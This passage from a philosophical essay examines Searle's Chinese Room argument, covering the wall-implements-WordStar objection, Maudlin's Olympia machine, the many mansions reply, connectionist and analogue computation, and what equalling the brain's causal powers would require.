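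But this common pattern is itself causal, since in each version the inputs make the output come on. Chalmers includes causation in his definition of implementation, which says that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. On this definition, a program specifies a causal organization, and the question is whether such an organization can be enough for understanding. Searle's evidence that it can't is the room and the pipes, so the argument from different materials adds little to those examples.

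Dennett's defense of running programs also depends on speed, which he thinks intelligence requires. If one machine runs a program a million times slower than another because it is made of beer cans and string, he is willing to call only the fast one a mind. Dennett understands strong AI as the claim that the right program gives a computer a mind *provided it runs fast enough*. This is a reasonable thesis, but Searle could fairly reply that it makes the program alone insufficient for a mind.

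Dennett also attributes a weaker kind of intentionality to the machine than the kind Searle says it lacks. He thinks a running program can have "derived" intentionality, because we can usefully explain and predict its behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He says people have only this kind as well. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks their own thoughts are about hamburgers whether or not an observer finds it useful to interpret them that way.

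Searle also accuses strong AI of dualism, the view that mind and matter are distinct. If the mind is a program, he argues, it has no intrinsic connection with the brain, and a "Cartesian mental substance" or a "Hegelian world spirit" could run it just as well. Functionalists can accept most of this. A pianist and a violinist can play the same waltz, but neither can play it without an instrument. A mind could likewise need some material without depending on any particular kind. Functionalism allows for minds in souls but doesn't require them.

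### The wall that runs a word processor

All of this assumes there is a fact about which program a thing is running, which Searle came to doubt. He had already written in 1980 that "everything is a digital computer". Ten years later, according to the Stanford entry, he argued that someone could interpret the molecules in a wall as running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in their movements has the same formal structure. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer who interprets something as computing. He called this an obvious point that he should have seen ten years earlier.

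If he is right, strong AI has a worse problem than being false. Searle had insisted in his original article that whether a machine has a mind can't depend on how somebody chooses to describe it, because then anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

Suppose someone knocks on both sides of a wall at once. She calls the knock on the left the first input of the toy circuit and the knock on the right the second. She calls whatever the molecules are doing a moment later "the output fires". On this occasion the wall has done what the circuit does. Chalmers describes a more general argument of this type that Hilary Putnam made in 1988. Putnam thought that for nearly any object and any given period, say from 12:00 to 12:10, we could match the object's successive states to those of a simple automaton so that every transition follows the automaton's rules.

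A match between a program's steps and the movements of molecules in a wall is no better than the replay of a recording, because it covers what happened but leaves out the counterfactuals, or what would have happened in other circumstances. According to the Stanford entry, Ned Block and John Haugeland both objected to Searle on these grounds in 2002. Block argued that Searle ignores the counterfactuals. Haugeland required a causal process that reliably carries out the program's operations. He also thought that a symbol has to be something the system can write and later read back, so a pattern of molecules that nothing in the wall could retrieve is not a symbol.

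Chalmers includes the same requirement in his definition. For every rule in the program, including rules that a particular run never uses, the corresponding physical state and input must reliably cause the right next state. For a complex program, he also requires each component of the computation to correspond to a separate part of the physical system.

A patient interpreter might find labels that make the wall match the toy circuit in every case, because there are only four. Chalmers accepts that everything implements some simple computations, and that the computer on his desk runs a text editor and a clock program at the same time. But he claims that very few things implement any particular complex computation.

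Chalmers gives an example with 1,000 components, each of which can have 10 values. The whole system then has 10^1000 possible states, and for each one the program prescribes a single successor out of 10^1000 candidates. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy all these conditions is less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000). This estimate treats the wall's behavior as random, which it isn't, but nobody has suggested a reason why that behavior would tend to match a word-processing program. Chalmers concedes that he has no proof, since every proton might, for all anyone knows, have an infinitely rich inner structure. But he thinks that people who believe walls run every program need a remarkably strong argument.

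Searle also inferred that, because physics doesn't define symbols, they depend on observers. Georges Rey replied in 2002 that this doesn't follow, and he seems to be right. Physics doesn't define kidneys either, but they filter blood whether or not anyone observes them.

The wall argument is also awkward for Searle. If a system runs a program only under an observer's interpretation, then this is true of the man in the room and of the water pipes. Searle can say that he was accepting his opponents' assumptions for the sake of argument. But if we accept that formal structure is never really in a system, we can no longer use the pipes to show what formal structure fails to do.

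In 1991, Fodor objected that Searle's setup doesn't run the brain's program because a man carries out the steps. This objection is also about what counts as running a program. Searle replied that, on Fodor's view, the man fails to implement the steps precisely because he sets out to implement them.

The retort is unfair to Fodor, who was objecting to an extra link in the causal chain, regardless of what the man intends. But neurotransmitters are extra links too, so Fodor needs to explain why a man can't come between two steps if a chemical can. Chalmers's definition doesn't help him, because it requires only that each state reliably cause the next, and a careful enough man with a complete rulebook would meet that requirement.

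### Building Olympia

The best answer to the wall argument is that running a program depends partly on what a system would do in other circumstances. Maudlin had already found a problem with this idea. He was arguing against computational theories of consciousness, but his argument is also relevant to understanding.

Maudlin doesn't rely on the intuition that pipes or beer cans can't have minds. He calls that strategy the "ploy of funny instantiation" and rejects it, because he finds it just as mysterious that neurons can give rise to a toothache. Instead, Maudlin argues that three claims can't all be true:

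- **Sufficiency:** for any conscious state, there is a program and an input such that anything running that program on that input has the state.
- **Necessity:** nothing is conscious unless it is carrying out a computation that isn't trivial.
- **Supervenience:** what a system experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity going on in it during that period.

To show the conflict, he designs the laziest machine that could run a given program. The program is for a Turing machine, which reads and changes symbols on a tape one at a time. At each step, a table of rules determines what the machine writes, where it moves and which internal state it enters next. Suppose that running this program on a certain tape is enough for a toothache. Maudlin builds his machine in five steps:

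1. He starts with Klara, a machine that runs the program in an ordinary way. Klara may be clockwork as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each of which stores one symbol by being full or empty.
2. He works out which trough Klara visits at each step of the toothache run, and puts the troughs in that order. If Klara returns to a trough, he adds a second one at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.
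3. He replaces Klara with an arm that carries a hose along the row. Rods and barriers beside the troughs make the arm fill, empty or ignore each one exactly as Klara would have done.
4. He adds a float to each trough and latches it at the water level that the trough should have when the arm arrives. The arm releases the latch as it passes. In the toothache run the level is always right, so no float moves. If a trough held the wrong symbol, its float would rise or fall.
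5. He connects each float by a chain to a separate copy of Klara. A piece of wood jams each copy's gears in the state that the program has reached at that step. If a float moves, the chain pulls out the wood, that copy takes over and the arm stops.

Another copy at the end of the row continues the program once the arm has finished. Maudlin calls the whole device Olympia, after the mechanical woman in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*. If the program for a toothache ran for a thousand steps, the device would need about a thousand copies of Klara.

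After the third step, the machine only replays a fixed sequence. The arm would do the same things whatever the troughs contained, so by the necessity claim the machine has no toothache. With the floats and the copies of Klara added, Olympia does what the program prescribes whatever is on the tape. It now runs the program by the standard that disqualified the wall, so by the sufficiency claim it has a toothache.

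But the copies of Klara do nothing during the toothache run. Apart from the release of the latches, the only activity is the arm moving along the row and changing the water levels, as it did before the copies were added. If experience depends only on activity, adding idle machinery can't have produced a toothache.

Maudlin strengthens the argument with an even smaller change. He hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy, where it touches nothing. If anyone pulled out the wood, the gears would now jam on the metal.

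| Arrangement | What moves in the toothache run | What happens if the tape is different | Toothache, if computation decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm alone | arm and water | arm makes the wrong changes | no |
| Olympia | arm, water and latches | a copy of Klara takes over | yes |
| Olympia with the metal in place | arm, water and latches | the copies stay jammed | no |

The last two arrangements behave identically throughout the run, yet the computational theory implies that pieces of metal that touch nothing would end the toothache. In another version, the chains slowly rust until they would snap if a float pulled on them. The theory then implies that the toothache would disappear from one run to the next, even though all the parts moved in the same way.

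### Ways out of the conflict

One response is that the physical activity isn't really the same, because the machines would behave differently with other tapes. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball game. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path, and a physicist would explain its motion in the same way. A different push would have sent the ball through the gap, but that doesn't make this roll a different process.

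Another response is to give up the supervenience claim and let experience depend on what a system would do as well as what it does. Maudlin imagines future researchers who record every neuron in a person's brain during two periods and find exactly the same firings. Between the two periods, a synapse that played no part in either has broken. On this view, the researchers would have to consider whether the person was conscious the first time and unconscious the second. This is possible, but few people who study the brain would take it seriously.

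In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle argues that Maudlin misconceives the difference between an algorithm for computing something and the actual computations. A computationalist who agrees could say that Olympia and Klara get the same results by different computations, and that only Klara's bring about a toothache. But it is hard to explain, without adding something to the idea of running a program, why Olympia's computations don't bring one about too.

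The argument may seem not to apply to understanding, because understanding is partly an ability. A person who understands Chinese could answer questions that nobody has asked her, whereas a toothache is fully present while it lasts. Jamming the copies of Klara would leave Olympia unable to answer any other question, so it is less strange that this would deprive Olympia of understanding than that it would deprive Olympia of a toothache.

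Maudlin replies that people exercise their abilities in particular acts. Suppose Olympia runs a program for conversing in Chinese, and the arm alone produces an answer about the hamburger. Olympia would mean what it wrote if the pieces of metal were out of the way but not if they were in place, even though it would write the same characters in the same way in both cases.

A human case makes this less absurd than it sounds, but doesn't rescue the computational theory. An actress who speaks Chinese might recite a line that she once learned purely by sound, without thinking about what it means. She can understand the line, but that ability plays no part in her reciting it. Similarly, Olympia's machinery for dealing with other questions plays no part in producing this answer. Running the program might, in some sense, give Olympia the ability to answer without making this answer an exercise of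 understanding.

Maudlin contrasts Olympia with an example from Arnold Zuboff's "The Story of a Brain" (1981). Zuboff imagines cutting the connections between a brain's neurons and giving each neuron a cartridge that stimulates it whenever the other neurons would have. The neurons can then drift across the universe and still fire in the old pattern. A computationalist can deny that the scattered brain thinks, because no neuron's firing depends on another's anymore. Olympia is harder for the computationalist to dismiss because it has the dependence that a program requires, although the machinery that provides it stays idle.

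Maudlin says that his argument establishes Searle's conclusion that having a mind takes more than running a program, but he doesn't infer that minds need flesh and blood. His argument leaves open whether a silicon brain could be conscious, or a hydraulic one in which pulses of water replace nerve impulses, because in both, each part really does act on the next. Someone can therefore accept the argument and still disagree with Searle about the water pipes, at least if the water itself works the valves.

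Klara isn't affected either. What it finds in a trough influences what it does next, just as a number in an ordinary computer's memory does when the processor reads it. A computationalist could therefore attribute minds only to machines in which each step of the computation helps to cause the next. Chalmers's definition would need this as an extra condition, since it doesn't obviously exclude Olympia. Strong AI as Searle defined it would be false, because the program alone would not be enough for a mind. But the amended view would still cover nearly every computer that anyone is likely to build, including one that simulates a brain, unless a stricter standard is correct. One such standard is integrated information theory, which is based on a machine's physical connections and not its program.

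## The many mansions reply and the charge that it redefines AI

As Searle reports the many mansions reply, its defenders object that his argument presupposes that AI is only about analogue and digital computers, which "just happens to be the present state of technology". They say that people will eventually build devices with whatever causal processes he considers essential for intentionality, and that those devices will be artificial intelligence. They therefore don't need to show that a program can be enough for a mind. They conclude that he has said nothing against AI's ability to produce and explain cognition.

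Searle doesn't explain the name "many mansions." It evidently alludes to the Gospel of John, where Jesus tells his disciples, "In my Father's house are many mansions." "Mansions" is an old word for dwelling places, and the idea seems to be that AI also has room for many kinds of machine.

The defenders add "assuming you are right" when they mention the causal processes that Searle considers essential. They grant, for the sake of argument, that running a program isn't enough for understanding, which is what Searle set out to prove. So their reply objects only to drawing a wider conclusion from the Chinese Room argument, not to the argument itself. Someone who believes in strong AI can fall back on the reply if Searle's argument succeeds.

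The opening complaint of the many mansions reply is slightly misdirected, since Searle's argument is about programs. He chose a man with a rulebook because a program can run on anything that follows its steps. New hardware escapes the argument only if it produces understanding by some means other than running a program.

### Searle's answer

Searle's only objection to the many mansions reply is that it "trivializes the project of strong AI", because any artificial way of producing and explaining thought would now count as AI. He says the original claim was interesting because it was a precise thesis: mental processes are computational processes over formally defined elements. If AI no longer means that thesis, his objections no longer apply, because there is no testable hypothesis for them to address.

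Searle means it when he says he has no objection. Near the end of the article, he says that machines can think, because people are machines and they think. He says a man-made machine could think too if its nervous system were sufficiently like ours, perhaps even if it worked by different chemistry. He also accepts that a digital computer could think, because people run any number of programs and they think. He denies only that something could think *solely* because it runs the right program.

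The charge of triviality holds for part of the reply. If "artificial intelligence" means whatever artificially produces cognition, then artificial intelligence produces cognition by definition. But the defenders also predict that people will one day build such a device, and that prediction could be false. Leibniz would have denied it, since he thought no machine could perceive anything. A materialist might also deny it, thinking the engineering will always be too difficult.

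Suppose a company claims that its drug cures a disease, and a trial shows that it doesn't. The company answers that it will find another cure. This may well be true, and it doesn't change what "cure" means, but the company was still wrong about the drug. Defenders of the many mansions reply are in a similar position if they used to claim that programs were enough.

Searle accuses defenders of the many mansions reply of abandoning strong AI's thesis, but the thesis he has in mind is slightly different from the one he began with. At first, he described strong AI as the view that the right program is enough for a mind and explains how people think. Now he describes it as the view that mental processes *are* computational processes. A device that understood Chinese by a non-computational process would be compatible with the claim that the right program is enough, because there can be more than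 one way to produce understanding. But it would contradict the claim that all mental processes are computational. Anyone who expects such a device therefore has to reject the thesis as Searle now puts it, rather than merely weaken it.

### What AI researchers claimed

Whether the defenders have redefined AI depends on what the term meant before. Searle coined the name "strong AI" and accepted weak AI, so he can't have thought that the strong thesis defined the whole field. But early in the article he said that he would use "AI" to mean the strong version from then on. The reply looks like a redefinition partly because its defenders use "AI" in the ordinary, wider sense.

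This double use of the word may also explain some of the hostility to the article. In 1980 Douglas Hofstadter, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called the argument a "religious diatribe against AI". Searle did not object to most of what AI researchers did, but a reader could easily miss that.

However, Searle did not invent the thesis. He reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, wrote in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as in human beings. Their paper was about GPS, a problem-solving program that, according to the paper's title, "simulates human thought". Searle also cites a 1979 lecture in which Newell said that the essence of the mental is the operation of a physical symbol system, a physical device that stores symbols and rearranges them by rules. This is very close to the view that mental processes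 are computations. Searle adds that many AI workers were shocked by his suggestion that human mental phenomena might depend on the physical and chemical properties of human brains.

Other researchers held looser views. In 1979 McCarthy wrote that machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs", and that most machines that can solve problems seem to have them. A simple thermostat has no program, so this differs from the claim that the right program produces a mind. Searle objected that a theory of the mind has to explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. In 1980 McCarthy attributed understanding of Chinese to the process in the man's head only if it met certain other conditions.

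Schank meant something more modest by "understand" than Searle did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1978 explanation that his program SAM understands a story if it can create "a linked causal chain of conceptualizations" representing what took place. For the hamburger story, the chain might run from the burnt hamburger to the customer's anger and then to his leaving without paying. A program could build this chain without knowing what a hamburger is. By 2015 Schank was saying that no computer can "understand when you tell it something".

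The comments published with Searle's article were divided too. Fodor agreed with Searle that running the program of a person's brain isn't enough to have that person's beliefs, while Minsky, Sloman and Croucher thought that running a program might create a mind. Block suggested that we may need to revise our concept of understanding if certain robots turn out to belong to the same natural kind as people. Members of a natural kind share an underlying nature, as diamond and graphite are both carbon.

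The thesis had prominent supporters, but accepting it was never part of the definition of AI. Searle can fairly say that Newell would be changing his position if he adopted the many mansions reply, but the charge would be unfair to an engineer who only ever wanted to build a machine that thinks.

### Three different aims

The argument about redefinition is confusing because people pursued at least three aims under the name of AI.

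| Aim | What would achieve it | Does it require programs to be enough for understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Build something that thinks | a device that understands, by whatever means | no |
| Explain how people think | a correct account of what produces understanding in people | no |
| Show that programs are enough | a program that gives understanding to whatever runs it | yes |

Researchers could achieve any one of these without the others. If they grew a copy of a real brain from living cells, they might build something that thinks without learning how it thinks. Neurologists might explain human understanding without being able to build anything. And a program might be enough for understanding even if people understand in a different way.

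The Chinese Room argument is directed at the third aim. It affects the first only if programming is the only way to build a thinking machine, and it leaves open whether computation is part of the explanation of human thought. According to the Stanford entry, Fodor argued in 1980 that there was considerable evidence that mental processes involve manipulating symbols, and that Searle offered no alternative explanation. Even if Fodor was right on both points, manipulating symbols could be part of how people understand without being enough for understanding.

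Defenders of the many mansions reply promise to achieve the first two aims, since they say that AI will "produce and explain" cognition. They have good reason to combine these, because engineers would have to find out what the right causal processes are to build them on purpose, and that would largely explain understanding. But by saying "whatever these causal processes are", defenders also admit that nobody knows yet. They are promising to find an explanation later, which doesn't replace the one that proponents of strong AI claimed to have already.

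Simon later made a different retreat in a 2002 paper with Stuart Eisenstadt, described in the Stanford entry. They distinguished two theses. "Logical strong AI" is the view that any program that passes the Turing test, by conversing so well that people can't tell it from a human, must understand. "Empirical strong AI" is the view that people can program a computer to convincingly satisfy the ordinary criteria of understanding. Simon and Eisenstadt conceded that Searle had refuted the logical thesis but considered the evidence for the empirical one overwhelming.

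Unlike the defenders of the many mansions reply, Simon and Eisenstadt still expected programmed computers to understand. They discussed three existing programs that, they said, learn what words mean by connecting them with things detected through sensory input. Searle never ruled out a thinking computer, so he could allow that such a computer might understand, but he would deny that the program made it understand. He answered the robot reply by arguing that sensors only give the man in the room more symbols to process.

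### A new kind of machine or a new kind of computer

Defenders of the many mansions reply might expect future devices to think because of what they are made of, and Searle agrees with that. They might instead expect devices to think because of some new way of computing. In that case they still accept the thesis he attacked, and they need another answer to his Chinese room and water pipe examples.

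One way to tell which they mean is to ask whether a device would still understand if it were rebuilt in another material with the same pattern of states and transitions. An artificial brain that understood because of its chemicals would lose its understanding when rebuilt in pipes. If its makers insist that the pipes would understand too, they think understanding depends on the pattern.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reply as one about *computers*, which future engineers might give intentionality by means other than programming. This makes the ambiguity harder to avoid. A computer with a special chemical in its circuits might then understand while running a word processor. Searle would have no objection in principle, because the chemical, not the word processor, would explain the understanding.

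Ray Kurzweil's appeal to future methods shows how easily the two ideas merge. After Searle reviewed one of his books, he and Searle argued in the letters pages of The New York Review of Books in May 1999. Kurzweil wrote that human thinking emerges from the unpredictable interaction of millions of "self-organizing chaotic processes", and that "we can build machines the same way". He expected researchers to learn how by reverse engineering the brain, examining it in microscopic detail and re-creating what they find.

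Searle had objected that nobody could digest a pizza by putting it into a computer simulation of a stomach. Kurzweil answered that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest it. He said he was proposing "functionally equivalent re-creations" of the brain's "causal powers", not a mere simulation of the brain.

An artificial stomach digests because it contains something like acid and enzymes, so Kurzweil's comparison suggests a new kind of machine. Searle replied that he had no objection in principle to artificial hardware that duplicates the brain's power to cause consciousness through a different chemistry from that of neurons. But he also quoted Kurzweil's prediction that "we will be software, not hardware". Software can move from one material to another, which nobody thinks is true of a stomach's ability to digest. If minds are software, Kurzweil is defending strong AI after all.

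Searle complained that "functionally equivalent" is ambiguous. A device might be equivalent to a person because it behaves as if it were conscious, or because it actually causes conscious states. His pocket calculator produces answers to sums at least as well as he does, but it doesn't have the conscious thoughts he has when he works them out.

The example is somewhat unfair to Kurzweil. A calculator and a person can reach the same answer by very different steps, whereas Kurzweil wanted machines that reproduce the brain's internal processes. Equivalence in organization is a stronger condition than equivalence in behavior, even if it doesn't guarantee consciousness. But Searle is right that calling the equivalence "functional" doesn't show that it guarantees consciousness. To show that, Kurzweil would need something like the argument from gradual replacement.

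The appeal to chaos doesn't take Kurzweil's machines beyond Searle's argument either. In mathematics, a process is chaotic if tiny differences at the start soon lead to large ones, and a very simple rule can produce this. One such rule is to multiply a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, multiply the result by 4, and repeat with each answer. The eighth answer is about 0.40 if the starting number is 0.200, but about 0.13 if it is 0.201. The man in the room could work out either series with a pencil, and the difficulty of predicting the result wouldn't help him understand it.

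### Networks that learn

Connectionist machines are the most likely example of a new kind of computer that might escape the argument. They are built like the toy circuit but on a much larger scale, and they can learn by adjusting the weights of their connections, so nobody has to write rules about restaurants for them.

The man can also simulate a network that learns, because he can follow a rule for changing the weights. In the toy circuit, the first input has a weight of 0.6, and the output fires if the total is at least 1.0. Suppose a trainer wants the output to fire when only the first input does. The man is told to add 0.1 to that weight whenever the trainer marks the output as wrong. After four corrections the weight is 1.0, and the output fires. The circuit has learned something, but the man needn't know what the input stands for or why the trainer wanted the change.

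If a connectionist network runs on an ordinary computer, it is a program, and Searle's argument applies to it as it does to Schank's program. If engineers build the units as separate physical parts, the network has causal powers that a man's calculation lacks. Searle could then accept that the network understands, but only if its physical parts explain why. Connectionists usually think that the network's organization explains it, so they have to dispute his verdict on the Chinese gym and can't rely on the many mansions reply.

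The Stanford entry's discussion of large language models gives a recent example. Schank's team wrote its program and database by hand, so the program's sentences about restaurants would rarely surprise them. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text and can write whole paragraphs that surprise their programmers. This is a remarkable change in what programs can do, but the models are still programs, and a man with enough time could do their calculations.

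The entry also reports that the philosopher Paul Thagard thought autonomous cars had refuted the Chinese Room argument. But Searle assumed from the start that a program could produce behavior as good as a person's, so a self-driving car doesn't contradict him, even if it shows that programs can do more than some people expected. Better performance might still make the intuitions behind his argument less convincing, since people formed them when computers could do very little.

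### Continuous processes

Analogue computers are a harder case. A digital computer works in separate steps with separate symbols, whereas an analogue computer is usually said to work with quantities that vary continuously. The depth of water in a tank, for example, can keep a running total of how much has flowed in. The defenders of the many mansions reply mention analogue computers as part of *present* technology, so they apparently didn't expect these to be the solution. But someone else might, since neurons' firing rates vary continuously.

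The original room doesn't strictly cover continuous processes, because the man follows a rulebook one step at a time. Suppose a tank starts with 100 centimeters of water and drains at 10 percent of its current depth per minute. The rate falls with the depth, and the man can approximate this by assuming that the rate stays constant between his calculations.

| How the depth changes | Depth after one minute |
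|---|---|
| the man calculates once | 90.00 cm |
| the man calculates twice | 90.25 cm |
| the man calculates ten times | 90.44 cm |
| the real tank drains continuously | about 90.48 cm |

Searle can get as close as he likes, but no finite number of steps takes him through every depth the water passes through. His second premise was that he could run any program without understanding Chinese, but his rulebook only lets him approximate this process, not run it.

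Searle's defenders could answer that a close enough approximation should do. Small random disturbances in neurons don't stop a Chinese speaker from understanding a story, so errors smaller than these are unlikely to matter. Chaos complicates this answer, because small errors grow and the calculation will soon differ from the brain it was meant to copy. But two Chinese speakers' brains also differ, and both speakers understand. The man therefore needs to approximate *a* brain that understands, not predict what one particular brain will do.

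Someone might insist that understanding requires continuous processing. Searle's rulebook argument would then not apply to analogue machines, but digital brain simulators would be unable to understand, because they also work in steps. The brain simulator reply would therefore fail, at least for ordinary computers, for a reason unrelated to Searle's.

A better way to extend Searle's argument is to change the man's job. In the water-pipe example he turns valves on and off, but he could instead open them gradually while watching a gauge. He would then be operating a continuous system, and he could still have no idea that it was answering questions about hamburgers.

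MacLennan (1994), in *Words Lie in our Way*, argues that analogue and digital computation don't differ essentially in how formal or how open to interpretation they are, so arguments such as Searle's are equally good or bad for both. The draining tank example supports his view. Electric charge leaking from a capacitor can follow the same equation as the water, so the same pattern can occur in different materials. The depth of the water could also represent a shrinking population or someone's savings, and the equation doesn't determine which.

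Thermometers are no exception, because their connection with the world makes the difference whether they are analogue or digital. The height of a thermometer's mercury depends on the temperature and doesn't just stand for it by agreement, but a digital thermometer's numerals depend on the temperature too. Fodor had already asked for such a connection without requiring anything analogue.

If MacLennan is right, the defenders can't avoid Searle's objection by appealing to an analogue computer, but Searle gains little either. His case against such a computer relies on the water-pipe example, and critics who think a system of pipes with on-off valves might understand will think the same of one with adjustable valves. The comparison shows only that whoever is right about digital machines is probably right about analogue ones too.

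Searle's thesis also looks less precise than he claimed, because he doesn't explain whether a continuously varying depth of water counts as a "formally defined element". MacLennan considers the concept of a computer too imprecise for a scientific claim about the mind, and restates the claim as one about discrete formal systems in physical form. On that definition, an analogue mind would fall outside the thesis even though the same objections applied to it. *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020) notes that philosophers still had no accepted account of the difference between analogue and digital fifty years after Nelson Goodman began the discussion in 1968.

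### Whether the revised claim is testable

Searle's last complaint is that the many mansions reply leaves no testable hypothesis. He has a point about its wording, because the defenders name no causal process and set no date. If one device fails to understand, they can always say that a later one will.

But strong AI has a similar problem, because when one program fails, its defenders can always propose another. Searle therefore relied on a thought experiment, which he describes as a way to "test any theory of the mind". If a thought experiment counts as a test, a precise thesis is easier to test than a vague one, but testing it doesn't require a laboratory result.

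Searle's complaint also fits badly with another remark in the same article. He called it an empirical question whether other physical and chemical processes could produce intentionality, like the question whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll. The many mansions reply's general promise that some device will one day understand may be untestable, since it gives researchers nothing to look for, but by Searle's own account a proposal about a particular material should be testable. If someone claimed that a silicon device understands because of specific electrical properties, researchers would at least know where to start.

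A chemist can test whether a new chemical can replace chlorophyll by supplying light, water and carbon dioxide and checking for sugar. It is less clear how researchers would test whether a new device understands, because nobody knows of a substance to check for. Searle doesn't accept behavior alone as proof, and he credits animals with mental states partly because their bodies resemble ours. A device with a new chemistry would lack that resemblance, however convincing its behavior.

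Simon and Eisenstadt thought nobody could settle such questions without a definition of "understand" that provides a test. Using their own definition, they found it easier to establish understanding in a machine than in a person, because we can see exactly how the machine works. Searle drew nearly the opposite conclusion in his exchange with Kurzweil. He wrote that once we know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behavior is no evidence that it is conscious.

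Searle's rule doesn't apply to the future devices described in the many mansions reply, because they wouldn't work by shuffling symbols. Their behavior could therefore count as some evidence of understanding, and researchers could add to it by comparing the device with a brain. For instance, if they found that people stop understanding speech whenever a certain brain process stops, they could check whether the device has that process. But a device with a different chemistry won't match the brain in every detail, so researchers would have to know which details matter, and Searle doesn't explain in his article how to tell.

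## What having the brain's causal powers would require

Searle holds that a machine could think if it had causal powers equal to the brain's. He believes the brain simulator lacks them but accepts that some future device of the kind promised in the many mansions reply might have them. Whether he is right in either case depends on what these powers are and how closely a machine would have to match them.

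### From "brains cause minds" to equivalent powers

Searle summarizes the argument in the abstract of his 1980 article. He takes it as an empirical fact that causal features of the brain produce intentionality in people and animals. From this he infers that any mechanism able to produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, which he means as a "trivial consequence".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the fuller version he published in 1990. From his three premises about form and content, Searle first concludes that programs are not enough for minds. He then adds a fourth premise, that brains cause minds, and draws three more conclusions:

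1. Anything else that caused minds would need causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains.
2. An artificial brain would have to duplicate the "specific causal powers" of brains, and it could not do this just by running a program.
3. Human brains do not produce minds solely by running a program.

If Searle is right about programs, brains don't produce minds solely by running them. The conclusions about other minds and artificial brains are harder to assess because "equivalent" can mean two things.

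Aspirin relieves headaches, so any other drug that relieves them must share that power. But a chemist can't tell from this what to look for. Aspirin works by blocking certain enzymes, and it also thins the blood. Another drug could relieve headaches without doing either.

Having the brain's causal powers could likewise mean being able to produce a mind by any means. Searle's claim about equivalent powers is then trivially true, because anything that produces a mind is able to produce one. It could also mean sharing the particular chemical properties by which brains produce minds. The claim is then a substantial one about nature, and the premise that brains cause minds doesn't support it.

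Searle's first conclusion requires causal powers at least equivalent to the brain's, while his second requires the brain's specific causal powers. If "specific" refers only to the power to produce minds, he is repeating what he had already concluded about programs. If it refers to the brain's chemistry, he needs another premise.

Even on the trivial reading, the 1980 version is slightly too strong. Searle says that an artificial mind would have to duplicate the powers of the *human* brain, but he also thinks that dogs have mental states. A dog's brain can't do everything a human brain can, so a machine could have some mental states without having all the powers of a human brain. To understand Chinese, it would need only the powers sufficient for understanding Chinese.

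Searle answers the brain simulator reply by saying that the simulator leaves out the brain's causal properties. On the trivial reading, this just means that the simulator can't produce understanding, which the reply's defenders dispute. On the biochemical reading, it would give him an independent reason to deny that the simulator understands, since anyone can check that water pipes release no neurotransmitters. But he would have to show that neurotransmitters, or something else the pipes lack, are necessary for understanding.

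In his 1980 reply to the commentators, Searle denied that he was using the brain's causal powers as an argument against strong AI. He said he was arguing that running a program doesn't guarantee that a machine has those powers. His only support for that claim is the Chinese room and water-pipe examples, so a defender of strong AI who rejects his verdict on them has no further argument to answer.

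### Which reading Searle uses

Some of Searle's later statements fit the trivial reading well. Whitmer, who defends Searle in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, quotes his 1982 remark that a system with a mind might use a different chemistry, as long as it could "cause what the brain causes". Other passages in Searle's work seem to require more.

| Searle's claim | What a machine would need |
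|---|---|
| Any mechanism that produces intentionality has powers equal to the brain's (1980) | the ability to produce a mind |
| The brain simulator leaves out the brain's "ability to produce intentional states" (1980) | the ability to produce a mind |
| A system with a different chemistry must still cause what the brain causes (1982) | the ability to produce a mind |
| Intentionality is as likely as lactation to depend on its specific biochemistry (1980) | probably a particular biochemistry |
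| Stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff" (1980) | a suitable material |
| An artificial brain must duplicate the brain's specific causal powers (1990) | either |

Searle can consistently be certain that a thinking machine must be able to produce a mind and suspect that only a few materials have this ability. But he sometimes uses the first claim to support the second. Right after calling pipes and stones the wrong kind of stuff, he says that only something with the brain's causal powers can have intentionality. This is true on the trivial reading, but it leaves open whether pipes have those powers.

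Searle argues for the biochemical reading in a passage that Whitmer quotes. He complains that strong AI makes cognition the only biological process completely independent of the biochemistry of its origins. His examples of other biological processes include cell division, digestion, photosynthesis and lactation. If all of these depend on their chemistry, it would be surprising if thinking did not.

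The strength of this argument depends on its examples. Digestion and lactation are chemical processes, so they depend on chemistry. Martin Ringle, a computer scientist who commented on the article in 1980, compared Searle's view to an ancient belief that only living creatures such as birds and insects could fly. Aircraft fly with engines and aluminum instead of muscles and feathers. Animals also keep time and find their way home, and people have built clocks and compasses. A list of biological abilities that included these would make thinking look less exceptional. Searle needs a reason to group thinking with digestion rather than flight, beyond the fact that it happens in living things.

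### Martians and chlorophyll

Searle is more open to other materials than his comparison with lactation suggests. In the 1980 article, he says that Martians might have intentionality even though their brains are made of different stuff. He allows that man-made machines might have it too, and thinks a close enough copy of our nervous system obviously would, because exactly duplicating the causes would duplicate the effects.

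Dennett quotes a later passage in which Searle asks you to imagine that someone opens your skull and finds silicon chips instead of neurons. You would still know that you had a mind, so you would learn that silicon can produce one. Searle concluded that logic alone cannot rule out any type of substance in advance.

Searle compares the question about Martians to whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. Biologists can investigate this, but the answer may depend on how they define photosynthesis. Some salt-loving microbes capture light energy using retinal, a form of vitamin A, instead of chlorophyll. Unlike plants, they don't use this energy to turn carbon dioxide into sugar. They photosynthesize only if the definition includes any capture of light energy for use by a cell, whether or not the cell makes sugar with it.

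Biologists who disagree about the word can still agree on what the microbes do. But people who accepted the same account of Martian chemistry and behavior might still disagree about what was going on in the Martians, since some might doubt that they understood anything.

John Marshall, another of the 1980 commentators, thought Searle's openness to other chemistries gave "the whole game away". He asked how Searle could know he had built a silicon mind without an abstract description of what it shared with ours. Such a description couldn't mention carbon or silicon, so it would be the kind of account functionalists want.

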